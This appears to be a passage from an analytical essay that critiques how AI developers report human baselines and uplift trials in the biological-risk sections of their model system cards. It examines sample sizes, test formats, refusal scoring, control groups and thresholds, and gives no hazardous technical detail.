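Those totals combine the best parts of three companies' reports, and the reporting on any single test fell well short of them. OpenAI's reporting on ProtocolQA, a test of laboratory troubleshooting, at least partly met 11 of 20 applicable criteria, while its reporting on a set of long-form biology questions met 8 of 22. The best reporting on a single test met 11 of 23 for Anthropic and 5 of 19 for Google. A developer could therefore improve a good deal by copying what its competitors already do. None of the three reports included an example question, a full account of elicitation or the specific results that would have changed the developer's conclusion.

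The human comparisons were also incomplete. All three companies used some version of the Virology Capabilities Test. OpenAI and Anthropic reported a human score but no labelled confidence interval for the model's score. Google reported the interval but no human score.

The auditors think many of these gaps are easy to close, since a developer can look up the experts' score in the benchmark's original paper. This is good advice if the developer also checks that its model took the same test. Two of the audit's own case studies show how easily a mismatch can occur.

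### One virology test in two formats

In its o3 report, OpenAI used a version of the virology test in which the model picked a single correct answer. Both o3 and its predecessor, o1, scored 59%, so the newer model appeared no better at virology troubleshooting. After the report came out, SecureBio recommended the harder, all-or-nothing format, in which o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%.

The auditors suggest that the easier format may have reached its ceiling, which would hide the newer model's progress. A ceiling of 59% is fairly low, although ambiguous or faulty questions could produce it. Chance could also explain much of the pattern. If both versions had about 322 questions, as the final version does, and the two models' mistakes are unrelated, the gap between the models is uncertain by about 7.5 points either way in each format. A tie in one format and a nine-point lead in the other would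 then both be compatible with a true lead of about five points. The two versions also had slightly different questions.

This case is much stronger evidence about the human comparison. The same model scored 59% or 44% depending mainly on the format, and the virologists' average of 22.1% comes from the harder format. Comparing o3's single-answer score of 59% with that average would give a lead of 37 points instead of 22. If each single-answer question had five options, a model guessing at random would score 20%, nearly matching the virologists' average.

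### Gemini with and without human scores

Google's report compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models. Its chart showed the new model scoring somewhat higher on all six chemical and biological tests, but readers couldn't tell whether those scores were high enough to worry about.

The audit redrew the chart with expert scores from three outside papers. Gemini then outperformed the experts on three tests and was plausibly within the margin of error on the other three. The original chart showed a modest improvement on last year's model. The redrawn one shows Gemini roughly level with specialists or ahead of them, which is much closer to what capability thresholds are about.

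One of the added scores, the virologists', isn't comparable with Google's result, as the auditors acknowledge in the chart's caption. Google used the single-answer format of the virology test, while the virologists' score came from a harder format. o3 scored 15 points higher on the easier format, and o1 scored 24 points higher. If it had helped the virologists as much, they would have scored between 37% and 46%, so the redrawn chart makes them look much weaker than they were. The other expert scores came from different studies with different participants, so "expert" may not mean the same thing across the chart.

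Google could have published the 22.1% with a warning about the format, which would have been more useful than giving no human score. Better still, it could have rerun Gemini in the format SecureBio recommended. When a model and a borrowed baseline were tested in different formats, retesting the model is nearly always cheaper than recruiting another few dozen virologists.

### Changing the test and retesting the people

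OpenAI had a good reason to change the ProtocolQA test, and the change meant it needed a new baseline. The research organisation FutureHouse wrote each ProtocolQA question by putting an error into a published laboratory protocol, describing the failed result and asking how to fix the procedure. OpenAI's open-ended version uses 108 of these questions.

According to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which covers the flagship model OpenAI released in September, the company gave the new version of the test to 19 scientists with PhDs and more than a year of laboratory experience. OpenAI uses their 80th-percentile score, 54%, as an indicative threshold. Astra scored 41.4%, or 45.4% if its refusals count as correct answers.

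Retesting people was the right response, but a few missing details make the result hard to interpret. The most important is whether the scientists could use the internet. The protocols are public, so someone with a search engine might find the original and look for the difference. Ho and Berg argue that it is unclear what the benchmark itself measures, because a real attacker can also look up the correct protocol.

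The threshold also depends on very few people. With 19 scientists, the 80th percentile is roughly the fourth-best score. A 95% confidence interval for the true 80th percentile of such scientists runs from the eighth-best score to the best.

OpenAI doesn't give the scientists' average. If their scores followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 to 15 points, the average would be between 41% and 46%, almost exactly the range of Astra's two scores. Although Astra fell below OpenAI's threshold, on this assumption it did about as well as a typical scientist in the group, so a developer with a different threshold could have announced that its model had matched the experts.

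### What two 2026 reports disclose

The table lists the human baselines described in the biology sections of OpenAI's Astra report and Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published in July. "Elsewhere" marks a detail that is missing from the section but available in other published sources.

| Model and test | Source of baseline | People | Qualifications | Time | Tools | Pay | Uncertainty |
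|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, virology | SecureBio | 36 | "Virology experts" | Elsewhere: 30 minutes per question | Elsewhere: internet | Not given | 78th percentile, no interval |
| GPT-6 Astra, ProtocolQA | OpenAI | 19 | PhD, over a year in a laboratory | Not given | Not given | Not given | Not given |
| GPT-6 Astra, tacit knowledge | Not given | Not given | "Expert" | Not given | Not given | Not given | Not given |
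| GPT-6 Astra, TroubleshootingBench | OpenAI | 12 | PhD | Not given | Not given | Not given | Not given |
| Claude Opus 5, virology | SecureBio | Elsewhere: 36 | "Expert" | Elsewhere: 30 minutes per question | Elsewhere: internet | Not given | Not given |
| Claude Opus 5, RNA design | Dyno Therapeutics | 57 | "Leading edge" of the US job market in machine learning for biology | Two to three hours at most | Not given | Not given | Not given |

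Four of the six entries include the number of participants, and one includes a time limit. None includes the tools participants had, their pay or the uncertainty in their score, so none meets STREAM's minimum for testing conditions.

Anthropic deserves some credit for details it has published before. It says its earlier system cards describe its virology tests in detail, and it links to the page that lists those cards. STREAM gives no credit for this, but a determined reader can search the cards for the details. Naming the card and section would have made them much easier to find.

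Anthropic ran only automated tests on Opus 5 because it considered the model no more capable in this area than its existing Claude Mythos 5. It therefore recruited nobody for the report, and both human baselines come from outside organisations.

### The same virologists, two thresholds

OpenAI's reporting of the virology test has improved since the o3 report. OpenAI now uses SecureBio's preferred format, says that the question writers included PhD candidates, and gives the number of baseliners (36), which SecureBio omitted from its blog post.

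The virologists averaged 22.1%, and their 78th percentile was 30.8%. If their scores follow a bell curve, the standard deviation is about 11 points, and the average is uncertain by about 4 points either way. Astra scored 55.8%, so the small number of virologists can't explain its lead.

OpenAI rounds the 30.8% to 31% and uses it as a threshold. Anthropic uses the average and considers a model's score notable if it reaches 22.1%. A model that scored 27% would therefore pass Anthropic's mark and miss OpenAI's, although both companies compare it with the same 36 people. Opus 5 scored 59%, so the difference no longer affects either company's latest models.

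OpenAI's 31% is probably a little too high for the 80th percentile. Each virologist answered only selected questions, and luck affects scores more on a short test. This spreads the scores out, which raises the 80th percentile without changing the average. If each virologist answered 20 questions, correcting for luck would lower the 80th percentile to about 28%. Neither company mentions in these sections that the virologists answered only selected questions, although STREAM asks developers to disclose this.

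The models' scores aren't quite comparable with each other either. Anthropic tested several versions of Opus 5, including one without safeguards, and reported the highest score. This is a cautious way to estimate what a model could do if misused, but it means the 59% is a maximum over several versions, while the 22.1% is an average over people.

Short summaries can make such results sound more conclusive. In April 2026, SecureBio tested a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and found that it did better than "all expert human scores" on its fixed question sets. This could mean that the model beat every individual expert, or it could be the much weaker claim that the model beat the experts' average on each test.

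### Refusals and a consensus of experts

Models sometimes refuse to answer questions about dangerous biology, which people taking part in human baselines don't usually do. OpenAI therefore reports two scores for each of these four tests, one that counts refusals as failures and one that counts them as successes. It regards the higher score as a conservative upper bound.

On the tacit-knowledge test, the outcome depends on how refusals are counted. OpenAI wrote the test's 60 multiple-choice questions with the consultancy Gryphon Scientific. Astra scored 63% with refusals counted as failures and 90% with them counted as successes, while the experts scored 80%. Those percentages correspond to 38 correct answers and 16 refusals. Excluding refusals, Astra got 38 of 44 right, or 86%, so it would probably have passed the threshold if it had answered everything.

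OpenAI counts this test as passed. That puts Astra above the expert thresholds on three of the four tests, and as a precaution OpenAI treats the model as having reached its "High" level. If refusals counted as failures, Astra would be above the threshold on only two tests.

The 80% is also unusual as a human score because it comes from a group vote. OpenAI took the experts' most common response to each question and checked how often it was right. Groups tend to do better than their members. If five experts each answered two thirds of the questions correctly and made unrelated mistakes, a majority of them would be right on about 79% of the questions. Without the number of experts or their individual scores, readers can't tell how far the typical expert fell below 80%. A model could score well above that expert and still fall short of the threshold.

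A group score, such as a vote by experts, is a fair comparison if the worry is a model that could replace a panel of consultants. But OpenAI uses these four tests to judge whether a model can help novices, and a novice who could consult even one expert would already be much better off.

### Twelve experts and a test nobody can look up

OpenAI built TroubleshootingBench to avoid one weakness of ProtocolQA. The company asked scientists to write down protocols they had used, alter several steps of any that came from a publication, and invent realistic errors. The benchmark has 156 questions about 52 protocols that aren't available online, so an internet search should help people less, and models are unlikely to have seen the answers in training.

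Twelve other experts with PhDs supplied the baseline. The 80th percentile of their scores was 36.4%. Astra scored 48.4%, or 63.5% with refusals counted as successes. With only 12 people, there is a 7% chance that all of them scored below the true 80th percentile of experts like them, so their scores alone can't set the upper limit of a 95% interval for that percentile.

OpenAI doesn't say whether all 12 answered the whole test. At ten minutes a question, 156 questions would take 26 hours, so they may well have answered only some of them. OpenAI gives the fields of the scientists who wrote the questions, such as virology and genetics, but not of those who answered them. A protein engineer's wrong answer to a question about a virology protocol would lower the baseline but show little about how hard the question is for a virologist.

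OpenAI thinks this test and the tacit-knowledge test may be close to saturation, the point at which a test can no longer separate stronger models from weaker ones, and is considering retiring them. That would leave the virology test and ProtocolQA as its two tests with human baselines at this level. Astra scores well above the experts' threshold on one and below it on the other. Any replacement will need new baseliners, which is a good opportunity to record their fields, time limits and tools from the start.

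### A baseline collected since 2018

The largest group in the table comes from Dyno Therapeutics, a company that designs viruses for delivering gene therapy. Participants receive RNA sequences, each with a measured score, but aren't told what the score represents. They have to predict the scores of other sequences and design new ones that score as high as possible.

Anthropic describes the conditions more fully here than for its virology test. Participants were told to spend no more than two to three hours, and the models could use tools for up to two hours. Dyno graded people and models by the same rubric, and Anthropic compared each model's average over eight runs with the human scores. When Anthropic gave models a full day and eight earlier graded attempts to learn from, it left out the human baseline because no participant had had that help, a practice other developers could usefully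 copy.

The age of the baseline is a bigger concern. Dyno has tested its 57 participants since 2018, and software and biological AI models have improved enormously in that time. Recent participants may have used a modern chatbot, which wasn't available in 2018. Splitting the results by year, or at least giving the number of participants before and after 2023, would show whether this matters.

Anthropic also calls the participants "human candidates", which suggests that the task was part of a hiring process. Job applicants have a strong reason to do well, and a reason to spend longer than three hours if nobody is checking. Extra effort and extra time would both raise the baseline and make Opus 5's result more impressive, but Anthropic doesn't describe the incentives or say whether anyone enforced the limit.

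Its summary goes further than the main results. Anthropic set two thresholds in advance, the 75th percentile of participants and the best participant's score. Opus 5's average passed the 75th percentile on both parts of the task, and one of its eight runs beat the best participant on a newer measure of prediction. Anthropic describes this as "matching top US labor-market performers". The averages support that description if "top" means the best quarter of this group, but they don't show that the model usually matches the best participant.

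### Tests without a human score

Neither company has human scores for every test. OpenAI uses four tests of advanced biological design to assess its higher "Critical" level, and sets their thresholds without a human baseline. It based three of the thresholds partly on a survey of 14 outside experts, and says that choosing a threshold was difficult. It does not explain why it has no human baseline, although STREAM asks for an explanation.

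One of the four tests concerns AAV, a harmless virus used in gene therapy. The model predicts how well altered versions of the virus's shell will package their contents. Anthropic has a test with the same name, also developed with Dyno, and notes that no human baseline is available for it. Anthropic instead compares results with the score of an existing protein model.

The two tasks share a name but differ substantially. OpenAI's model receives 5,000 examples with known results and can search the web, while Anthropic's receives no labelled examples of the sequences it must judge and has no internet access. The companies also measure success differently. If Dyno published a human score for "AAV capsid packaging prediction", it could serve as a baseline for at most one of the tasks, and a developer in a hurry might apply it to the wrong one.

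### Human parity in a set of games

The same care is needed outside biology. OpenAI claims in its launch post for Astra that the model beat a human baseline for efficiency on 96% of the levels in ARC-AGI-3, "effectively reaching human parity". The baseline is the number of actions people took in these games.

R&D World reports two details that change the claim. Astra took fewer actions than the median human on 96% of the levels it completed, which may not be the same as 96% of all levels. It also had help from OpenAI's own software, which preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next.

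That software may be fair, since a person playing a game remembers what they were thinking a moment ago, and giving the model a similar memory arguably brings the two closer together. But readers need a separate result to know what Astra can do without the software, or how it compares with models that lack it. The comparison with humans also covers only the number of actions, not time or cost. On the levels it completed, Astra averaged about half as many actions as the median human.

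### Google, Meta, xAI and newer reports

The evidence on the other large developers is older. In June 2025, Ho and Berg counted ten biological tests in Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4 and four in OpenAI's on o3 and o4-mini. They judged Google's testing of Gemini 2.5 Pro and Meta's of Llama 4 to be less comprehensive. About 80% of Google's biological tests were benchmarks, which often have a published human score that a developer can borrow. As far as Ho and Berg knew, xAI had not disclosed whether it ran such tests. These findings predate the companies' current models, so they don't show what the companies disclose now.

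In September, Anthropic published its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, which concludes that the model's remaining weaknesses limit its ability to substitute for scarce human experts. Anthropic's *Announcements* page lists two newer models, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, released on 9 November 2026. At that pace, a developer will reuse most of its human baselines from one report to the next. It could write a full description of each baseline group once and copy it into every later report, correcting it only when the test changes.

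## Uplift trials in developers' reports

In July 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, published a count of the human uplift trials that seven AI companies had reported. Anthropic had reported one, and DeepSeek, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Zhipu AI had reported none.

The institute's table gives no criteria for what qualified. OpenAI had published a GPT-4 trial with 100 participants in 2024, but the count may have covered only current models, or only trials described in a model report. In either case, "none" doesn't mean that a company had never run a trial.

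The count also couldn't include work that was still private. Anthropic didn't disclose its eight-person laboratory pilot from 2024 until September 2025. That November, it published results for Claude Opus 4 from a trial that it had left out of the model's report.

Trials that companies pay for jointly are hard to attribute to any one of them. In September 2025, Anthropic said it was co-sponsoring a larger laboratory study through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, with the non-profit Sentinel Bio. That description fits the 153-person trial by Hong and colleagues, whose participants used models from three developers. A count of model reports could easily miss this trial, although it was several times the size of any in the table below.

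The table covers four trials from Anthropic's reports on Claude Opus 4 (May 2025), Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) and Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026). "Later" marks a detail that Anthropic gave only in a subsequent report.

| | Opus 4, acquisition plan | Opus 4.5, virus protocol | Mythos Preview, virus protocol | Mythos Preview, attack scenario |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | Outside contractors | "PhD-level experts" | PhD-level biologists without weapons or defence expertise | PhD-level biologists without weapons or defence expertise |
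| Recruitment | Through SepalAI and Mercor | Not given | Not given | Not given |
| Treatment group | 8 to 10 | Later: 10 | 12 | 10 |
| Control group | 8 to 10 | Later: 11 | 6 | None described |
| Random assignment | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Does not apply |
| Time | Up to two days | Four days (later: 16 hours of work) | 16 hours over three days | Up to 16 hours |
| Control condition | "Basic internet resources" | Internet only | Internet only | None described |
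| Model's safeguards | Off | Off | Off | Off |
| Graders | Deloitte | Not given | Not given | Outside experts |
| Result | 63%, control 25% | 66.8%, 1.97 times the control | 4.3 critical failures out of 18 | No plan judged both highly uplifted and likely to succeed |
| Uncertainty | "± 13%", undefined | None in the text | None in the text | None in the text |

### Claude Opus 4 and the limit of 2.8

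In the Opus 4 trial, participants drafted a plan for acquiring a biological weapon, and the consultancy Deloitte graded the plans. Anthropic reports average scores of 25% for the control group, 42% with Claude Sonnet 4 and 63% with Claude Opus 4. It calculates an uplift of 1.70 times for Sonnet 4 and 2.53 times for Opus 4.

Anthropic's analysis had concluded that uplift of 2.8 times or less would keep the risk acceptable and that uplift of 5 times or more would add significant risk. The control group averaged 25%, so even perfect plans would have produced an uplift of only 4 times, and the trial could not have reached the 5-times threshold. The 2.8-times threshold corresponded to an average score of 70%, seven points above the Opus 4 group's average.

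Seven points isn't much for groups this small. Anthropic gives the control score as "25% ± 13%" and the Opus 4 score as "63% ± 13%", but doesn't define the "±". It could be the standard deviation of individual scores, the half-width of a 95% confidence interval, or the standard error of the average. Assuming nine people per group, the approximate formula for ratios gives these 95% intervals for the uplift:

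| If "±" means | Opus 4 | Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation | 1.8 to 3.6 | 1.2 to 2.5 |
| 95% confidence interval | 1.4 to 4.4 | 0.9 to 3.0 |
| Standard error | 0.8 to 7.6 | 0.5 to 5.3 |

All three intervals for Opus 4 include 2.8. This uncertainty doesn't undermine Anthropic's decision to release the model with stronger safeguards, known as ASL-3, because the decision required only reasonable doubt. Other evidence also supported it. Opus 4 scored above Anthropic's upper mark on a long virology task, and Deloitte's testers saw substantially increased risk in some parts of the process.

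Anthropic's conclusion that Sonnet 4 did not meet the bar for ASL-3 is less secure. The trial supports it only if "±", which the report does not define, means a standard deviation. Anthropic also tested an earlier version of Sonnet 4 that was probably less capable than the released one. But Sonnet 4 was clearly weaker than Opus 4 in Deloitte's testing and the automated tests, so the conclusion may well be right.

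The two ratios share a control group, so an unusual control participant would affect both. If the control average had been 22.5% instead of 25%, Opus 4's ratio would have been 2.8. In a group of nine, one person scoring about 22 percentage points lower would have lowered the average by that much.

Anthropic also doesn't say what the participants had studied, although the threshold concerns people with basic technical backgrounds. It says participants could use "any software tools", but not whether the control group's tools could include other chatbots. If some control participants used AI, the true uplift was probably higher than 2.53.

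### Claude Opus 4.5 and the threshold of 2

By November 2025, Anthropic was already applying ASL-3 safeguards to its strongest models and had to determine whether Opus 4.5 needed more. The next threshold, then called CBRN-4, concerned whether a model could substantially help moderately resourced state weapons programmes. Anthropic therefore recruited people with more expertise and gave them a harder task, writing a step-by-step protocol for reconstructing a virus. Deloitte designed the trial and the rubric.

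Anthropic registered two possible warning signs in advance: an average score more than twice the control group's, and an average of fewer than 4.5 critical failures out of 18. A critical failure is an error that would probably ruin the whole procedure. Participants with Opus 4.5 scored 1.97 times as high as the control group and averaged 5.8 critical failures.

Anthropic's summary lists the trial among the tests on which Opus 4.5 stayed below the threshold. The measured uplift of 1.97 was below the threshold of 2, but the two values are statistically indistinguishable here. The treatment group averaged 66.8%, and if one of its ten members had scored ten points higher, uplift would have reached 2. If individual scores had a standard deviation of 15 points, the 95% interval for uplift would run from about 1.5 to 2.6.

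Anthropic concluded that Opus 4.5 did not cross CBRN-4, while admitting that the case was "less clear" than it would like. The uplift ratio can't support that conclusion by itself. The critical failures support it better, because a protocol with several fatal errors doesn't work, even if it is much better than the control group's. But Anthropic could have made the same argument if the ratio had been 2.2. It had also warned that the thresholds were highly conservative and that crossing one would not settle the matter, so it is unclear what a ratio of 2.2 would have changed.

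The choice of control group mattered more than the 0.03 shortfall. Anthropic had run the same task with Opus 4, but gave those participants two days instead of four. Calculated from the published scores and ratios, the average score was about 27% for the Opus 4 control group and about 34% for the Opus 4.5 control group. Anthropic compared each model with its own control group because the longer time limit had also helped people without the model. If it had reused the older control group for Opus 4.5, the uplift would have been 2.4 times, well over the threshold.

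### Claude Mythos Preview and a new threshold

Anthropic repeated the virus task for Claude Mythos Preview, with a 96-point rubric that again included 18 critical failures. Anthropic reports that the 12 participants using Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 critical failures, while the 10 using the previous model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 6.6.

The improvement looks smaller against Opus 4.5, whose users averaged 5.6. Users of the newer Opus 4.6 did worse than Opus 4.5 users, perhaps by chance or perhaps because the Opus 4.5 participants could spread their 16 hours over four days instead of three.

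Mythos Preview users averaged 2.3 fewer failures than Opus 4.6 users and 1.3 fewer than Opus 4.5 users, but Anthropic doesn't report the spread of individual results. If the standard deviation was two failures, the 95% interval for the difference is 0.5 to 4.1 for Opus 4.6 and −0.5 to 3.1 for Opus 4.5. If it was three, even the difference from Opus 4.6 could be due to chance. Anthropic appropriately says only that Mythos Preview users did better "on average" than Opus 4.6 users, and keeps the word "significantly" for the comparison with the control group.

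The text never gives the control group's average number of critical failures, which readers need to judge how much the model helped. *Section 2*, an online summary of the report, gives the control group's average score as 0.27 out of 1 and the highest average as 0.68, for Mythos Preview working alone. If both figures are right, participants with Mythos Preview scored at most about 2.5 times as high as the control group.

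The threshold for an important signal had also changed, from an average below 4.5 critical failures for Opus 4.5 to one below 1.8 for Mythos Preview. Mythos Preview averaged 4.3, which would have met the old threshold but was far from meeting the new one. Anthropic doesn't point this out in its account of the trial.

There are decent reasons for the change. The task uses a known, published procedure, and Anthropic now treats it as evidence about known weapons. In the Opus 4.5 report, the task had counted towards the more demanding state-programme threshold. Anthropic had also said in November that it might revise the old threshold. But when a developer tightens its definition of a worrying result just as its model meets the old one, it should report the result against both, so that readers can judge whether the new threshold is better or only more convenient.

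The result is secure against the new threshold of 1.8 critical failures, because even the best of the 12 participants' protocols written with Mythos Preview had two. It is less clear how rare a working protocol would be. None of the participants produced one, but with so few people, the 95% interval for the true success rate extends to about 26%. That rate matters more than the average number of errors when a threat needs only one success.

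Anthropic also ran Mythos Preview on the task five times without a human but with extra tools. These runs averaged 4.0 critical failures, and all five scored at or above the middle of the human participants' range, so a biology PhD seems to have added little to what the model could do alone.

### Comparison groups carried over from earlier trials

Anthropic says that the Opus 4.5 results come from an earlier trial, but doesn't say whether the other groups all worked at the same time. The contents list of its earlier report on Opus 4.6 includes a virology protocol evaluation, so the ten Opus 4.6 participants may have come from that evaluation.

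The origin of the six-person control group is also unclear. Anthropic gives a three-day time limit for the Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6 groups but doesn't give one for the control group. The control group's average of 0.27 in the online summary matches the 27% implied for the Opus 4 control group in 2025, but this isn't good evidence that Anthropic reused the earlier group, because two separate groups could easily have the same average. The dates on which each group worked would show whether it was reused.

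Medical researchers call a comparison group from an earlier study a historical control. The main objection is that random assignment can no longer balance the groups. If Anthropic recruited stronger biologists in March than it had the previous summer, their greater skill would be measured as uplift. Graders may also have become stricter, or Anthropic may have improved the instructions.

Opus 4.5's result changed between Anthropic's reports. Its users averaged 5.8 critical failures in the November report and 5.6 in the April one, a difference of two failures across ten people. Regrading the old protocols could explain the change and would be good practice, but Anthropic doesn't mention having done so.

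A control group from an earlier trial also had older search tools. This matters less for Anthropic, which measures uplift against the tools of 2023, but using that baseline doesn't justify comparing people who had different amounts of time.

Reusing a control group can still be sensible, because each new one means asking more people to work on a hazardous task. A developer could make reuse much more reliable by having one panel grade old and new protocols together in random order, without knowing which is which. It could also recruit a few new control participants and check that they score about the same as the old ones, although with six people this check would detect only a large change.

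With only six people in the control group and 12 in the treatment group, a difference also has to be more than one standard deviation to be statistically significant, as Mythos Preview's advantage evidently was.

### An uplift trial without a control group

In the trial most relevant to CB-2, Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons, ten PhD-level biologists had to construct a plan for a catastrophic biological attack. All ten could use Mythos Preview with its safeguards off. Outside experts judged how much the model had helped and whether the plan was likely to work.

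Anthropic calls this an uplift trial but doesn't describe a control group. The graders could recognise a good plan but couldn't see what the same person would have written with only the internet, so their ratings of uplift are informed guesses. Anthropic does compare the results with those of earlier models, which the graders found similar, and with experts' plans, which were largely feasible.

Anthropic would have considered the result notable if even one of the ten participants had produced a plan that was credible and substantially uplifted. This rule is sensible because one dangerous success may barely change an average. No participant produced such a plan. But if one in ten such biologists could succeed with the model's help, a ten-person trial would still have a 35% chance of recording no successes. If one in twenty could, that chance would be 60%.

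Anthropic relied more heavily on a separate exercise when it decided that Mythos Preview did not cross CB-2. Over a dozen experts questioned the model and rated its help from 0 to 4, where 4 meant rare insights comparable to those of a world-leading expert. Anthropic would have treated top ratings from a third of the experts, with a minimum of three, as a meaningful signal. Nobody gave a 4, and the median rating was 2.

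That result is unlikely to be due to chance. If a third of all such experts would have given a 4, the probability that none of 13 did so is about 0.5%. The bigger uncertainty is whether a rating given after a few sessions predicts what a determined team could achieve. Better statistics would probably not change Anthropic's decision, but the decision depends on these experts' judgement, and the ten-person trial adds little independent support.

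The decision on known weapons depended even less on the trials. Anthropic wasn't confident whether Mythos Preview had crossed the CB-1 threshold for these weapons and applied strong safeguards anyway, so a much larger control group would not have changed the decision.

### Why Anthropic ran no trial for Claude Opus 5

Anthropic skipped uplift trials for Claude Opus 5 because it judged the model no more capable than Claude Mythos 5, so the results were unlikely to change its risk assessment. This is a reasonable way to use scarce experts, as long as the developer can show that the new model is weaker.

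The automated tests didn't show this, since Opus 5 performed about as well as Mythos 5 on them and sometimes slightly better. Anthropic based its judgement partly on a small experiment in which each model had 24 hours and $10,000 to run a protein-design project. Mythos 5 delivered all 30 requested designs. One run of Opus 5 delivered 17 unranked designs, and the other delivered none.

Opus 5 failed largely because it got stuck checking its own work. Anthropic acknowledges that three runs are very few, but the lack of a human user is a more serious problem for any conclusion about uplift. A person working with Opus 5 might have noticed that it was stuck and told it to move on. If so, the gap between the models would be smaller in practice than in this experiment. A trial with people could have tested this, which is a fairly good argument for running one in close cases like this.

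In the *Claude Fable 5* report, which also covers Mythos 5, Anthropic wrote that Mythos 5 did not cross CB-2 but called this "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models. It also thought that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. An assessment of Opus 5 that relies on comparison with Mythos 5 is therefore uncertain too.

### The outside review of Claude Mythos 5.1

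Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 on 1 September 2026. Anthropic again concluded, "with some uncertainty", that the model had CB-1 capabilities but fell short of CB-2. Outside reviewers who examined the public evidence that month agreed that Mythos 5.1 probably did not cross CB-2, but they were more worried about how Anthropic had reached that conclusion.

They complained mainly that so much depended on the subjective judgement of a small group. By their reading, fewer than ten experts may have taken part in some of the human-run evaluations, and only three assessed the model's help with chemical weapons. They urged Anthropic to recruit more experts.

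For chemical weapons, the numbers support them. If a third of all qualified chemists would consider the model's help equal to a world-leading expert's, there would still be a 30% chance that none of three chemists thought so. With nine chemists, the chance falls to about 3%. For this question, going from three experts to nine would therefore help a great deal, and much more than going from nine to thirty.

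Adding more experts wouldn't remove a bias they all share, such as a tendency to underrate help outside their own specialism. A randomised trial with a control group would reduce reliance on their impressions, although experts would still have to grade the results.

The reviewers also warned that evaluations relying on experts' time may become impractical as models improve faster, and asked for new automated tests. This partly conflicts with their call for more experts, but Romero-Severson and colleagues propose basing automated tests on an occasional large trial, which could reconcile the two.

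They also objected that Anthropic had not disclosed any independent assessment of the model's chemical and biological risks, although it had done so for other risks. Anthropic does say in the report that input from outside evaluators contributes to its risk decisions in general. In April, it had said that outside groups, including government organisations, tested Mythos Preview for chemical and biological risks. Anthropic did not say in either statement whether anyone outside the company agreed with the conclusion.

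### The cost of publishing a trial

Nearly all these criticisms of Anthropic are possible only because it published the details they rely on. Both thresholds are public, so readers can see that the number moved from 4.5 to 1.8. Anthropic also gave the scores and explained the different time limits, so readers can calculate that an older control group would have raised Opus 4.5's uplift to 2.4. Similarly, in 2024 Gary Marcus based much of his criticism of OpenAI on a footnote the company had chosen to include.

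A company that publishes no trial avoids this criticism. The Future of Life Institute records "None" for it in its count, a fairly mild penalty compared with pages of objections to a control group of six. If critics scrutinise only published trials, a company's lawyers could reasonably advise it to keep its next trial private, especially if the result is close to a threshold.

In its Opus 4 report, Anthropic said it withheld some thresholds and results because they were sensitive, but shared its complete assessment with outside testing partners. Readers can't tell whether the unpublished results are more worrying than the published ones.

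The fairest way to compare companies is by what their evidence rules out. If "±" means a standard deviation, Anthropic's small Opus 4 trial put uplift between 1.8 and 3.6 times. That range is wide, but a company with no trial has given readers no range, so any claim that its model provides little uplift deserves less trust.

Future counts could discourage companies from staying silent by listing separately those that ran no trial, those that ran one but withheld the results, and those that won't say whether they ran one. They could also record the size of each group, because a simple yes or no doesn't distinguish a trial with six control participants from one with 76. They could further note when the control group worked and whether the developer set its threshold in advance.
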